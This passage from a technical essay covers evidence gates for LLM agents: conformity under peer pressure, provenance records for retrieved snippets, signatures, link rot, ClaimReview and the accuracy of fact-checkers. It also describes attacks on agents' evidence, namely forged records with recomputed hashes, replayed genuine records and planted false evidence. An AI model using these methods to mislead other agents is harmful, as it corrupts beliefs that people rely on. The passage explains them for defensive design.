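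Whether blocking changes to an agent's answers helps depends partly on how accurate its first answers are. Suppose, for illustration, that discussion leads an agent to abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. An agent that starts with 80% of its answers right loses eight right answers per hundred questions and gains six, so blocking the changes improves its accuracy. An agent that starts at 70% loses seven and gains nine, so blocking them lowers its accuracy.

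Instructing a model to be more stubborn has the same problem. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 models answer questions alone and then again after peers unanimously gave a different answer. They measured how often a model kept a right answer against wrong peers, and how often it accepted a right answer after starting with a wrong one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking models to reflect raised the first rate by 7.9 percentage points and lowered the second by 15.3. Five methods that required an immediate answer all followed much the same trade-off. A gate that receives no records is at the extreme of this trade-off because it preserves every right answer and blocks every correction.

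The exception was having models work through the question before answering. On MMLU subjects where they could reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. On harder science questions and factual recall, it brought the same trade-off as the other methods. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found that step-by-step reasoning reduced changes both from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right, and that models that had reached a wrong answer by reasoning were more likely to keep it even when all their peers were right.

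So the objection is strongest where the receiver can check an argument for itself, as with arithmetic, computer code or the date on an article. It is much weaker for a bare assertion, such as a claim that the mayor resigned, which nobody can confirm by reasoning alone. Giving reasons does not solve this, since wrong peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment were slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line rationale than when they only stated the answer.

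Theoretical results are similarly divided. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update by counting one another's answers, so a good argument has no special effect. If an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average among its neighbours, another round leaves its expected belief unchanged, and blocking the discussion does no harm on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's own critique of the discussion and shows that belief in the right answer tends to rise if those critiques favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the vote-counting result alongside another, in which discussion can outperform the initial majority vote if a response points strongly to the truth and some further conditions hold. How much harm a gate does therefore depends on whether the agents can recognise a good argument.

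Removing the gate would not necessarily make agents open-minded. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment by testing how well a model's current belief predicts its next change of belief. If an agent follows Bayes' rule, its current belief should not predict the direction of that change. A positive slope between the two means the agent tends to become surer of what it already thought. The worked contract's fallback has a slope of −0.1, so in rounds without evidence it errs the other way, drifting towards doubt.

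Training can also make models harder to mislead. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), training a 70-billion-parameter model to resist persuasion cut the rate at which it adopted misinformation by about 46 percentage points, from 61%. A model that rejected all persuasion would score perfectly on a test made up only of misinformation, so the paper also used a balanced test, in which half the persuasion pushed the model from a wrong answer towards the right one. Gates also need to be tested on both misinformation and valid corrections.

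One way to reduce entrenchment is to choose a better starting belief. A contract does not require an agent to start from its first guess, so the designer could collect answers from several agents before they talk to one another and start from the majority answer. Independent agreement then counts once, at the start, and later repetition does not strengthen the belief.

Another option is to accept arguments as records when a program can check them. *Pramāṇa* (2026), a proposed format for agents' claims, distinguishes measurements, inferences, analogies and citations, and gives each type its own verification step. The colleague's remark about the article could then be submitted as an inference from the printed date, which the gate can compare with the stored document. This works well for dates, calculations and code, but less well for analogies or arguments in ordinary prose, because checking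 them may itself depend on a model's judgement.

In Khosravi and Huo's system, the program that rejects a conclusion also identifies unfinished checks that could still justify a stronger one. They tested it on 480 tasks built from public records and scored justified conclusions out of 100. The average score was 30.1 when the program only rejected conclusions, 45.5 when it also pointed the agent to the missing checks, and 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks, when it finished the checks itself. An agent that was only shown the requirements reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks, while the full system reported none.

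Those tasks suited the method because the requirements were explicit and the program had a known place to look for each answer. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that a fixed script could also work under such conditions. In the mayor example, a designer could write a short list of sources, such as the council's minutes, the mayor's office and the local paper. The agent would then check those sources when it received an uncited objection, and whatever it found there could change its belief.

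## Checking where a snippet came from and whether it was altered

A gate can reject a forged or outdated snippet only if the record contains something to test. Alqithami's snippet format has no field for the case that the agent is judging or for the query that found the passage, although he recommends recording both. With those added, a record about the mayor might look like this:

| Field | In the mayor's case | Attack or accident it helps to catch |
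|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | The local paper | A passage from a site that is not on the approved list |
| Address | The article's web address | An invented article, which nobody can find at that address |
| Text hash | A fingerprint of the passage | Damage in transit, such as a lost "not" |
| Retrieval time | Tuesday, 9.40 am | Reuse of the record after it has expired |
| Case identifier | A number for the claim about this Monday | Reuse of the record for a different claim |
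| Query | "mayor resignation" | A search worded to favour one answer |
| Signature | A code covering all the fields above | Forged records and changes to any field |

The format stores only a hash of the address, which can't be turned back into the address, so a record meant for people should keep the plain address too. One article may also have several addresses, for example with and without a tracking code, and these have different hashes unless the program first converts them to a standard form.

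Logging queries exposes a slanted search only if somebody examines the log. Alqithami suggests publishing a search policy in advance, such as a requirement to search for counter-evidence, and then checking that the agent followed it. The log would also have to list the results the agent left out. He has not built or tested this check.

Records of tool output allow a stronger test. If a tool always gives the same output for the same input, the gate can run it again and compare the new output with the record. An auditor can likewise try to reproduce an entailment model's label using the recorded model version and context.

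### Why a hash alone does not authenticate a text

A SHA-256 hash sent with a passage catches accidental damage, but a forger can recompute it because the algorithm is public and needs no secret key. Suppose the passage reads "The mayor's office confirmed that she remains in post", and an agent relaying it changes the ending to "that she has resigned". If the agent also replaces the old hash with the hash of the altered text, the receiver's check will pass.

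In an experiment on scientific claims, Alqithami altered the text, date or context of 108 records. His gate rejected every altered record, while versions without the relevant check accepted them all. But the records carried an unkeyed hash and no signature, and he acknowledges that an attacker able to replace a record could recompute the hash. The test confirms that the checks catch crude changes, but they would have missed a forged record with a recomputed hash.

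One remedy is to get the hash from somewhere the attacker cannot write to, such as the publisher's own site. Another is to use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that the sender and receiver share. This works well inside one organisation, but anyone who can check a keyed hash can also make one, so it proves nothing to an outsider. A digital signature avoids this problem because the key used to check a signature cannot be used to make one.

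The signature has to cover the whole record. If a retrieval service signs only the text hash, an attacker can move the signed hash into a new record with today's date and a different case number.

### Genuine records at the wrong time or in the wrong case

Replayed records are genuine and pass every hash and signature check, so the gate has to compare their time and case with the present ones. Alqithami's freshness check accepts a record only if

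0 ≤ current time − time of issue ≤ Δ

where Δ is the longest age allowed. The lower limit rejects records dated in the future, which could otherwise remain usable for too long. With Δ set to seven days, as in his experiment, Tuesday morning's record stops working the following Tuesday. If no newer records arrive, replay can't trigger any update after that. A separate context check compares case identifiers, which would catch a fresh record about the mayor of the next town.

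The result of the freshness check depends on which time the record contains. If it contains the time of retrieval, a two-year-old article fetched this morning passes because the record is only a few hours old. Checking the age of the article itself requires a separate field for the publication date. The right Δ also depends on the claim, and should be shorter for facts that can change quickly, such as who is mayor, than for fixed ones, such as the mayor's date of birth.

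Neither check prevents double counting, because both examine one record at a time. If the same snippet arrived three times within the seven days, the rule that divides the odds by 4 would lower a belief of 60% to 27%, then 9%, then 2%.

A ledger of used records can prevent this if it lists each record's source and text hash. A ledger that lists whole records will miss a second fetch of the same article, because the new record has a different time and signature. In his synthetic study, Alqithami instead recalculated each belief from its starting point, using the set of distinct records received so far, so a repeated record had no effect.

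### What the signer vouches for

A signature on a snippet might confirm that a publisher wrote the text, that a retrieval service saw it at a certain address and time, or that a checker reached a verdict. These are easy to confuse when a screen displays only "signed". For example, a retrieval service can honestly sign a passage from a site that imitates a local newspaper, and the newspaper's signature on a real article does not show that the article was still online on a given day.

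For publishers, the most developed standard is C2PA's Content Credentials. The publishing software computes a hash of the content, adds statements about its origin and edits, and signs the bundle. The signing key belongs to the software or hardware that created the credential, and the core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to extensions. So anyone who wants proof that the local newspaper wrote an article should look for an identity statement, or for a signing certificate they know is the newspaper's.

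Photo and video files have room for a provenance credential, but a paragraph of text often isn't stored in such a file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance published with American, Canadian and British agencies, describes text as particularly challenging for this reason. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification lets publishers hide the credential in invisible characters, put it in a comment block, or attach it to a web page's HTML. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements all three methods. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but a retrieval program that cleans up unusual characters may well delete them. C2PA also allows a separate repository for credentials that a file cannot hold.

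The use of C2PA credentials for text is at an early stage in 2026. A library for signing web pages, writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, is at version 0.1.0. Signing is also optional, so an agent should expect most articles to have no credential.

A signed article's credential can't be used to verify a snippet, because it covers the whole article and a single paragraph has a different hash. The retrieval service has to check the article before splitting it up, then vouch for the excerpt itself. C2PA does something similar when one image contains another. The software checks the inner image's credential when the image is added and records the result, because later viewers won't have the original file and will have to rely on whoever did the check.

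A website could also sign the response that delivers a page. The usual encryption between a browser and a site protects the page in transit but gives the receiver no proof to show a third party. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a server sign chosen parts of a response, including a hash of the page. The receiver could then pass on the signed response as proof of what the server sent. Ordinary news pages rarely carry such signatures.

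A program can show that a text existed by a certain time by sending its hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. Because the authority receives only the hash, this works for text as well as images, but the signature doesn't show who wrote the text or where it appeared. C2PA uses such time-stamps and describes them as "proof of existence".

A web archive does more, since it visits the address itself and keeps a dated copy that anyone can read. The assurance comes from the archive's independence rather than from a signature. Archiving is also the only one of these methods that already covers a large share of ordinary web text. According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), its Wayback Machine held copies of about 72% of 5.4 million sampled addresses.

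A fact-checker could sign its verdicts using W3C's Verifiable Credentials, in which an issuer signs a set of claims about a subject. These credentials are mainly used for identity and personal attributes, such as qualifications, while fact-checkers commonly publish verdicts in ClaimReview, a markup format for web pages. PROV, another W3C standard, can describe a snippet's history, such as that it came from an article through a search that a particular agent ran. PROV doesn't include signatures, so someone has to sign the history separately.

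### Pramāṇa's checks for claims between agents

Verifiable Credentials and PROV record who issued an item or how it came about, but they do not specify how a receiver should test it against its source. *Pramāṇa* attaches a test to each of its four types of claim:

- For a measurement, the checker fetches the source record and compares the values.
- For a citation, it fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.
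- For an inference, it applies the named rule to the listed premises again.
- For an analogy, it recalculates the similarity to the reference case.

Each test marks a claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. The format extends A2A and MCP, protocols that agents use to exchange messages and call tools. Every claim must identify a place where a receiver can have it checked, and a claim that nobody has settled by a stated deadline becomes unverifiable. A verified or rejected claim must carry a signature and a hash of the source so that an auditor can repeat the check offline.

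*Pramāṇa* adds tests that general formats such as PROV lack. PROV records that an underwriting decision came from an applicant's file as a single link, which an auditor can read but not test. In *Pramāṇa*'s insurance example, the agent submits the applicant's figures as a measurement, the decision as an inference under a named rule, and the insurer's policy as a citation. The auditor can then look up the figures, run the rule and find the quoted sentence in the policy.

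How much a "verified" result proves depends on what was checked. Repeating a measurement or citation check on the same source gives the same answer. If a language model judges an inference, a second run may give a different answer, and the auditor can only compare the two. An analogy with no recorded similarity score counts as verified if the calculation produces any score, even a very low one. A citation check also passes if an attacker sets up a fake newspaper and quotes it accurately.

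The evidence for the design is mostly formal. A search of 38,563 possible protocol states found no rule violations, and the reference program passes its 84 tests. The insurance example used stand-ins for the real records, so it is not evidence about live web pages. A checker must reject a citation if the newly fetched source does not match the recorded hash. This rule makes sense for a policy document in a company's archive, but on a news site, a new advertisement or a changed list of related stories could make the checker reject a good citation.

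### Stolen keys and corrected articles

C2PA uses certificates to show whose key made a signature, alongside its list of trusted signers. In a certificate, an authority vouches for the link between a key and its holder. If somebody edits a file with a tool that does not update its credential, the next signer takes responsibility for the unrecorded change, and even a trusted signer may not know about it (C2PA, 2025).

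If someone steals the paper's key, the authority revokes the certificate and receivers should stop accepting new signatures from it. Older signatures are harder to judge because the thief can backdate a record. Suppose the theft happened on 10 June and a record is dated 3 June. If an independent time-stamping authority also signed the record on 3 June, the record existed before the theft and the receiver can still accept it. Without a time-stamp, the thief could have written the date, so rejecting the record is safer. The validation procedure in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification has steps for both time-stamps and revocation.

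A gate that stores the results of signature checks can miss a revocation, so Alqithami says the stored results must include the revocation state. His formal guarantees do not yet cover revocation. If older signature methods weaken, time-stamps can show that a signature predates the weakness. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum methods, once common software libraries support it reliably.

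Revoking a key doesn't help when the paper makes an honest mistake. Suppose it prints the spokesman's denial on Tuesday and corrects it on Wednesday. Tuesday's snippet still passes every check, and with a seven-day limit, the withdrawn denial can count as evidence against the resignation for almost a week after the correction. A one-day limit would reduce this risk but require more frequent fetching.

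Issuers of Verifiable Credentials can publish a status that marks a credential as revoked, so a fact-checker could withdraw a verdict this way. A retrieval service usually can't do the same for a snippet, because it can't detect a correction to the source page unless it visits the page again. In *Pramāṇa*, a claim reaches a final outcome only once, so a corrected source requires a new claim, and the old one remains in the log. An agent that holds the old claim has to find out about the new one.

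The safest course is for the agent to fetch the page again just before using a record to change an important belief. Hashing the passage and the whole page separately lets the agent tell whether the passage itself has changed or only the rest of the page. If the passage is gone, the agent should find out why before relying on it. If the passage is still there but the page has changed, the agent should read the new parts, because newspapers often put a correction at the foot of an article and leave the original sentence unchanged.

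### How often cited pages disappear or change

Fetching again often fails. The Internet Archive compared several studies of dead links with its own holdings:

| Sample | Addresses | Dead | Dead, but with an archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, all types of page, 2013–2023 | 5.4 million | 26% | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, general web pages, 2013–2023 | 1 million | 27% | 13% |
| Links from *New York Times* pages of 2013 | 88,000 | 40% | 38% |
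| Old Dominion University, 1996–2021 | 27.3 million | 65% | 65% |

Both percentages are shares of the whole sample. Older pages are much more likely to have disappeared, and 38% of general pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. The last two rows overstate the archive's coverage, because the researchers drew those samples from the archive or from links on pages it had saved. The full Pew sample is a better guide, and it suggests that about one address in ten is both dead and missing from the archive, while another 18% still work but have no archived copy.

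A page counts as live in these figures if the server returns status code 200 (success). But servers often return that code with an error page, a bot check or an empty frame. In one test in October 2026, Zhang (2026, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*) requested a random, non-existent address on each of about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a success code.

The study also covered 4,795 web addresses from ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts judged whether sources supported claims. A simple download program received a success code for 52.1% of them and a refusal for 25.7%. Of the pages returned with a success code, 23.2% lacked their main content, so the program could read only about 40% of the cited pages. A language model labelled the pages. In a blind check of 60 pages from across the whole study, a person agreed with a second model's review on 47 of the 57 that could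 be decided, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

The same problem distorts estimates of content drift, where a page still loads but no longer has the cited content. When Zhang treated every success code as a successful fetch, 21.9% of the cited sources appeared to have drifted. Excluding the failed fetches reduced this to 5.8%, so most of the apparent changes were pages that the program had never received.

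Earlier studies found far more change. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which over 75% of scholarly references pointed to web content that had changed since the citation, and a 2017 study that put the figure for doctoral theses at about 50%. The studies differ in both their samples and the question they address. A page can change in many ways without losing the relevant passage, so a rule that rejects any altered page would discard many citations that still hold.

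A program that only checks whether a page has changed can reduce false alarms by ignoring the page's code and layout. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares hashes of the human-readable text from one day to the next, and classifies a page as "unknown" when a hash is missing. An agent checking citations needs the same category. If a site returns a CAPTCHA instead of the page, the hash will not match, and a checker that follows *Pramāṇa*'s rule literally would reject the citation when it should call it unverifiable.

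Simple checks catch most of these false successes. Zhang measured the length of the text, compared the response with the one the site gives for a non-existent address, and tested for redirection to the home page. Together, these checks identified 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. Loading the page in a full browser recovers some of the rest, but it took about 20 seconds per page, compared with under 2 for a simple download.

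It is easier to save the evidence when the agent first reads it. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* describes the "Robust Links" approach, which archives a page when it is cited and adds the archived address to the link. If the newspaper later changes or removes its article, an auditor can still read what the agent read. The agent still has to check the live page for corrections.

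## What a fact-check verdict is worth and whether it can be signed

An agent that retrieves a snippet has to work out what the passage implies. When it retrieves a fact-check verdict, a fact-checker has already done that, and the agent has to find out which claim the fact-checker judged, on what scale, and how often they are right. Fact-checkers publish part of this information in ClaimReview, a format that dates from 2015. It is a block of code in the fact-check's web page that a program can read without interpreting the article.

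A ClaimReview record for last March's rumour about the mayor might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| claimReviewed | "The mayor has resigned" |
| itemReviewed, author | A local gossip blog |
| itemReviewed, datePublished | 4 March |
| author | The county's fact-checking site |
| reviewRating, alternateName | "False" |
| reviewRating, ratingValue | 1, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| url | The address of the full article |

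Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* requires only the claim, the verdict in words and the fact-check's web address, so a valid record can omit who made the claim and when. A numerical rating is also optional. Full Fact, a British charity, doesn't rate claims on a scale, according to its *Basic Usage of Claim Review*. It leaves the numerical fields empty and puts a summary of its findings where others put "False", so a program that reads only the numbers will miss its verdicts.

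The ClaimReview format has no signature. It belongs to Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for data in web pages, and a copy of its definition on MetaCPAN, a software archive, shows that it adds one property, the text of the claim, to the general format for reviews. Google's list of supported fields doesn't include a key or signature either. The website connects a record to a fact-checker, since Google requires the address of the fact-check to be on the same domain as the page that holds the record. Copying the record elsewhere breaks that connection. Anyone can also write a new record that names a respected fact-checker as its author.

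### What a signed verdict would contain

A fact-checker could sign a ClaimReview record as it stands, but the signature would then protect a record that leaves out much of what an agent needs. A useful signed verdict would include:

- The fact-checker's own key, not that of a search tool that passed the verdict on.
- The exact claim, with who made it, where and when. Google suggests keeping the claimReviewed text under 75 characters, which often leaves no room for context.
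- The date of the verdict and, for claims that can change, an expiry date. Schema.org already has an "expires" property that fact-checkers can use for this.
- The rating scale, with a definition of each rating. Google warns that scales differ subtly, particularly in the middle.
- The evidence, preferably with hashes. The agent could then see whether two verdicts rest on the same spokesman.
- An address where the receiver can look up corrections. The address can be part of the signed text, but the corrections themselves have to be kept elsewhere, because any change to the signed text would break the signature.

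*Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021) describes Full Fact's research into listing evidence, recording corrections and giving each claim a shared identifier. It concludes that existing Schema.org properties could provide much of what is needed if fact-checkers used them consistently.

No fact-checking organisation appears to issue cryptographically signed verdicts as a regular service in 2026. The "signed fact-check result" in Alqithami's scheme is the output of a checking tool, so its signature would authenticate the tool's answer, not a newsroom's judgement. W3C's Verifiable Credentials could already hold a newsroom's verdict, but the main obstacle is probably that no large user of fact-checks asks for signatures. Until one does, an agent can fetch the fact-check from the organisation's own site and keep a signed record of what it received.

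### Google Search drops ClaimReview

The largest user of ClaimReview was Google Search, which displayed the claim, the verdict and the fact-checker's name with the search result. On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would drop this display and six others, saying they were not commonly used and were "no longer providing significant additional value for users". The change did not affect how Google ranks pages or how others may use the data.

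The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that Google had given it no warning and that Google's new search results omit the fact-checker's conclusion. It cited more than 120 million views of fact-checks in the European Union over six months of 2024. A Google spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change was a minor cleanup that affected a very small share of results and had no impact on traffic in tests (Poynter, 2025). Both accounts can be accurate, since a very small share of Google's results is still a very large number. Neither the view count nor the traffic test measures how many people read a verdict in the search results and believed it.

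The data are still available to agents. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* describes an interface that lets programs search the same collection as Fact Check Explorer, Google's search page for fact-checks. According to a report reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google will continue to maintain the Explorer. Poynter put the total at more than 250,000 tagged fact-checks, and Schema.org's page for *claimReviewed* lists the property as used on between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains in August 2026.

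Publishers may add to the collection more slowly or less carefully. They had added the code largely to be more visible in Google Search, and Google's testing tool stopped checking it for errors in September 2025. Bill Adair of Duke University, one of the code's promoters, urged fact-checkers to keep using it because AI products may come to rely on it. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Mastering automated fact-checking* already teaches journalists to query the interface, but tells them to save the raw response and open the original article, since a language model may invent a rating.

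### How often fact-checkers agree

A verdict, signed or not, is only as reliable as the fact-checker's judgement. The accuracy of a verdict is hard to measure because there is often no better authority to compare it with. Researchers have instead compared fact-checkers with one another, and the results of these studies seem to conflict.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. A 2017 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put their agreement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This adjustment matters because fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so they can often agree by chance. Two checkers who each called 80%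 of claims false at random would agree 68% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They took 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, and a program found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The ratings were the same for 521 of these, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed:

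| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more specific ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| They published at different times, and Snopes found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include all Americans, so even here they disagreed about what the claim meant, not about what Carson wrote.

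The rate of one contradiction in 749 is probably too low. The researchers read only the cases where the ratings differed, so pairs of different claims that both happened to be false would have counted as agreement. In an appendix, *Matching claims*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report that when their program declared a match on hand-labelled data, it was right 75% of the time. If that rate held for the 749, about 187 would be mismatches, but the researchers found only 57.

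A third comparison, *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* from the Duke Reporters' Lab, found that fact-checkers disagreed on 3 of the 24 claims that several outlets checked during a debate.

The results differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of claims. Lim studied statements by presidential candidates, who often speak ambiguously, while Snopes checks many internet rumours that are plainly true or false. The results also depend on how middle ratings are treated. Lim found fairly good agreement on outright truths and falsehoods, and less on ratings in between. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had risen. Lee and colleagues do not consider this a contradiction, but it would lower a kappa calculated on the ratings.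 For an agent, a clear "True" or "False" is therefore better evidence than a middle rating, which often means that the claim needs splitting into parts.

High agreement between fact-checkers does not establish that they are accurate, because they can share sources or copy one another. For example, one claim was that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it "Unproven" on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later, citing the Snopes article. An agent that has both verdicts should not treat them as two separate investigations.

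### How accurate automated fact-checkers are

Professional fact-checkers cover only a small fraction of claims, so an agent is more likely to get a verdict from a program. A typical automated fact-checker searches for evidence and has a language model label the claim. Researchers usually score it against labels from people, so "accuracy" means agreement with those people. AVeriTeC, one of the main benchmarks, takes its claims from 50 fact-checking organisations.

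*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches a database of facts and then, if necessary, the web. It scored 91.9% on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia text, but 73.2% on AVeriTeC. These scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on true claims and on false claims. If the agent misjudged true and false claims at the same rate, a "refuted" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 11 on FEVER and 2.7 on AVeriTeC. It would lower a belief of 60% to 12% on FEVER and to 35% on AVeriTeC. Alqithami's fixed factor of 4 would therefore be too large for a checker of this quality on real-world claims.

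The test was also easier than normal use because Gong and colleagues removed claims without verifiable evidence and counted partly correct ones as refuted, leaving only two labels. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, kept all four AVeriTeC labels, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting or cherry-picked". They used a language model to turn the written guidelines of AFP, a French news agency with a large fact-checking service, into ten short guides on matters such as checking quotations, tracing statistics and judging whether sources are independent. The agent chose which guides to read at each step.

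With the guides, accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points across four models, to between 69.1% and 76.9%. The smallest gain, for a Qwen model, was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better searches. Giving two of the models AFP's original text raised accuracy by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, perhaps because the text mixes general principles with instructions meant for journalists. GPT-4o-Mini with the guides was more accurate than the larger GPT-4o without them, and cost less than half as much per claim.

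On the open web, the same system was right on only 46.7% to 62.9% of 199 recent claims. The researchers let it read only pages published before each claim, so it could not find the published fact-check. An agent in ordinary use often can, and it would then be repeating a newsroom's verdict rather than adding a second one.

| Test | Labels available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, FEVER | 2 | 91.9% (balanced) |
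| Gong and colleagues, AVeriTeC | 2 | 73.2% (balanced) |
| Chen and colleagues, AVeriTeC | 4 | 69.1–76.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, open web | 4 | 46.7–62.9% |

Results on one subject may not carry over to another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on four benchmarks. SANCTUARY, the best system on biomedical claims, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on those claims but about 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and weights rare and common labels equally. When systems received evidence that people had selected, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, so finding the right documents was the main difficulty.

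A model that had learned to label claims without reading any evidence had the highest accuracy on the same climate claims, 61.8%. Such a model relies on patterns in the wording, so its verdict gives an agent little information beyond the claim itself. An agent should therefore not set a likelihood ratio from a benchmark score alone. It also needs to know that the checker's verdict changes when the evidence does.

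Most of these tests used small, cheap or older models, and stronger ones available in late 2026 may do better. Even a better model cannot make up for evidence the search did not find. Attackers can also plant false evidence for automated checkers to find, and none of these scores reflects that risk.

### When "refuted" means that nobody found support

Two checkers can interpret the same evidence the same way and still issue different verdicts if they define their labels differently. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 718 claims from expert databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The agents' instructions allow "refute" both when the evidence contradicts a claim and when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. In AVeriTeC, "refuted" requires contradicting evidence, and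 a claim with no evidence either way is labeled "not enough evidence".

One of the 718 claims is that niobium-86 has an isomeric state, a relatively long-lived excited state of its nucleus, with a half-life of about 56.3 seconds. If an agent searches thoroughly and finds papers about niobium-86 but none that mentions such a state, the verdict is "refute" under the rules of Ai and colleagues and "not enough evidence" under AVeriTeC's. If the agent then finds a paper showing that the original report of the state was mistaken, both sets of rules count the claim as refuted. The dataset's correct label for the claim is "refute", the label it gives to states that physicists reported and later showed not to exist.

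Ai and colleagues defend their definition by placing the burden of proof on the claim. For them, "refute" means that the literature does not justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. This definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to add an entry to a scientific database, but it can cause errors in a gate that lowers the probability it assigns to a claim whenever it receives a "refuted" verdict.

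An unsuccessful search can be evidence against a claim, but its strength depends on how often the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose a search finds support for 80% of true claims and apparent support for 5% of false ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 against the claim (0.95/0.2) and lowers confidence in it from 60% to 24%. If the search finds support for only 30% of true claims, the ratio is about 1.4 and confidence falls only to 52.5%.

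Real searches vary at least this much. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, the best system's top five results included 73% of the relevant documents for biomedical claims but only 12% for climate claims. When Ai and colleagues tested a model that read five retrieved abstracts on 406 biology claims, it agreed with experts only 52.2% of the time, and it called too many claims refuted because it had not found support for them. Their own agent, which kept searching and stored what it found, agreed with experts on 80% of the claims from one database and 78% of those from the other.

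The boundary between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" is unclear even within one system. One of Chen and colleagues' agents searched for a remark that Amy Coney Barrett supposedly made at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing, found no source for the wording, and answered "refuted", which matched the benchmark. When it could not find an official 2020 figure for the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas, it answered "not enough evidence", although the benchmark labels the claim as supported. The agent lacked direct evidence in both cases. A carefully designed gate would therefore accept "refuted" as a contradiction only if the record includes a passage that contradicts the claim, and would treat other "refuted" verdicts as unsuccessful searches.

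### A right verdict on the wrong claim

A clearly defined, well-supported verdict can still mislead an agent that applies it to a different claim. Snopes gave a "True" rating to the claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. PolitiFact gave a "False" rating to the claim that only one person died that day. The two verdicts are compatible, but the program that Lee and colleagues used treated the claims as the same because they share so many words. An agent that made this mistake would treat the fact-checkers as disagreeing, or would reject the claim of five deaths because of PolitiFact's verdict.

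The program compared claims by their words, giving rare words more weight, and declared a match when the similarity reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 77 of the 1,178 labelled examples were true matches. The program found 69% of these, and a quarter of the matches it declared were wrong. Its overall accuracy of 96% is misleading because so few of the examples were matches. The researchers chose the threshold using these same examples, so the program may do worse on others.

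Mismatches lower a verdict's likelihood ratio in the same way that forged records do. Most fact-checks find a claim false, so a mismatched verdict will usually count against the agent's claim whether or not that claim is true. A signature would not help, because these verdicts are genuine.

Comparing meaning instead of words helps, but similar meaning is not enough either. "The mayor resigned on Monday" and "the mayor did not resign on Monday" are about the same event, and a verdict of "false" on one means that the other is true. What the agent needs is a logical relation between the claims, and the direction depends on the verdict:

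- If the fact-checked claim is false, the agent's claim is false when it implies the fact-checked one. A verdict of "false" on "the mayor resigned this week" also rules out "the mayor resigned on Monday" of that week.
- If the fact-checked claim is true, the agent's claim is true when the fact-checked one implies it. A verdict of "true" on "the mayor resigned on Monday" also confirms "the mayor resigned this week".

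Neither inference works in reverse. If the mayor did not resign on Monday, she may still have resigned on Wednesday.

Two claims can have the same wording and different meanings. The March record reads "The mayor has resigned", and this week's rumour may use exactly those words. In its definition of a *Claim*, Schema.org recommends including enough context to avoid ambiguity, but notes that many claims are easier to understand in the context where they appear or with a fact-checker's interpretation. The agent should therefore fill in the names, places and dates missing from each claim before comparing them. "The mayor had resigned by 4 March" and "the mayor resigned this Monday" are then clearly different claims.

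## Tests of whether a source supports the claim that cites it

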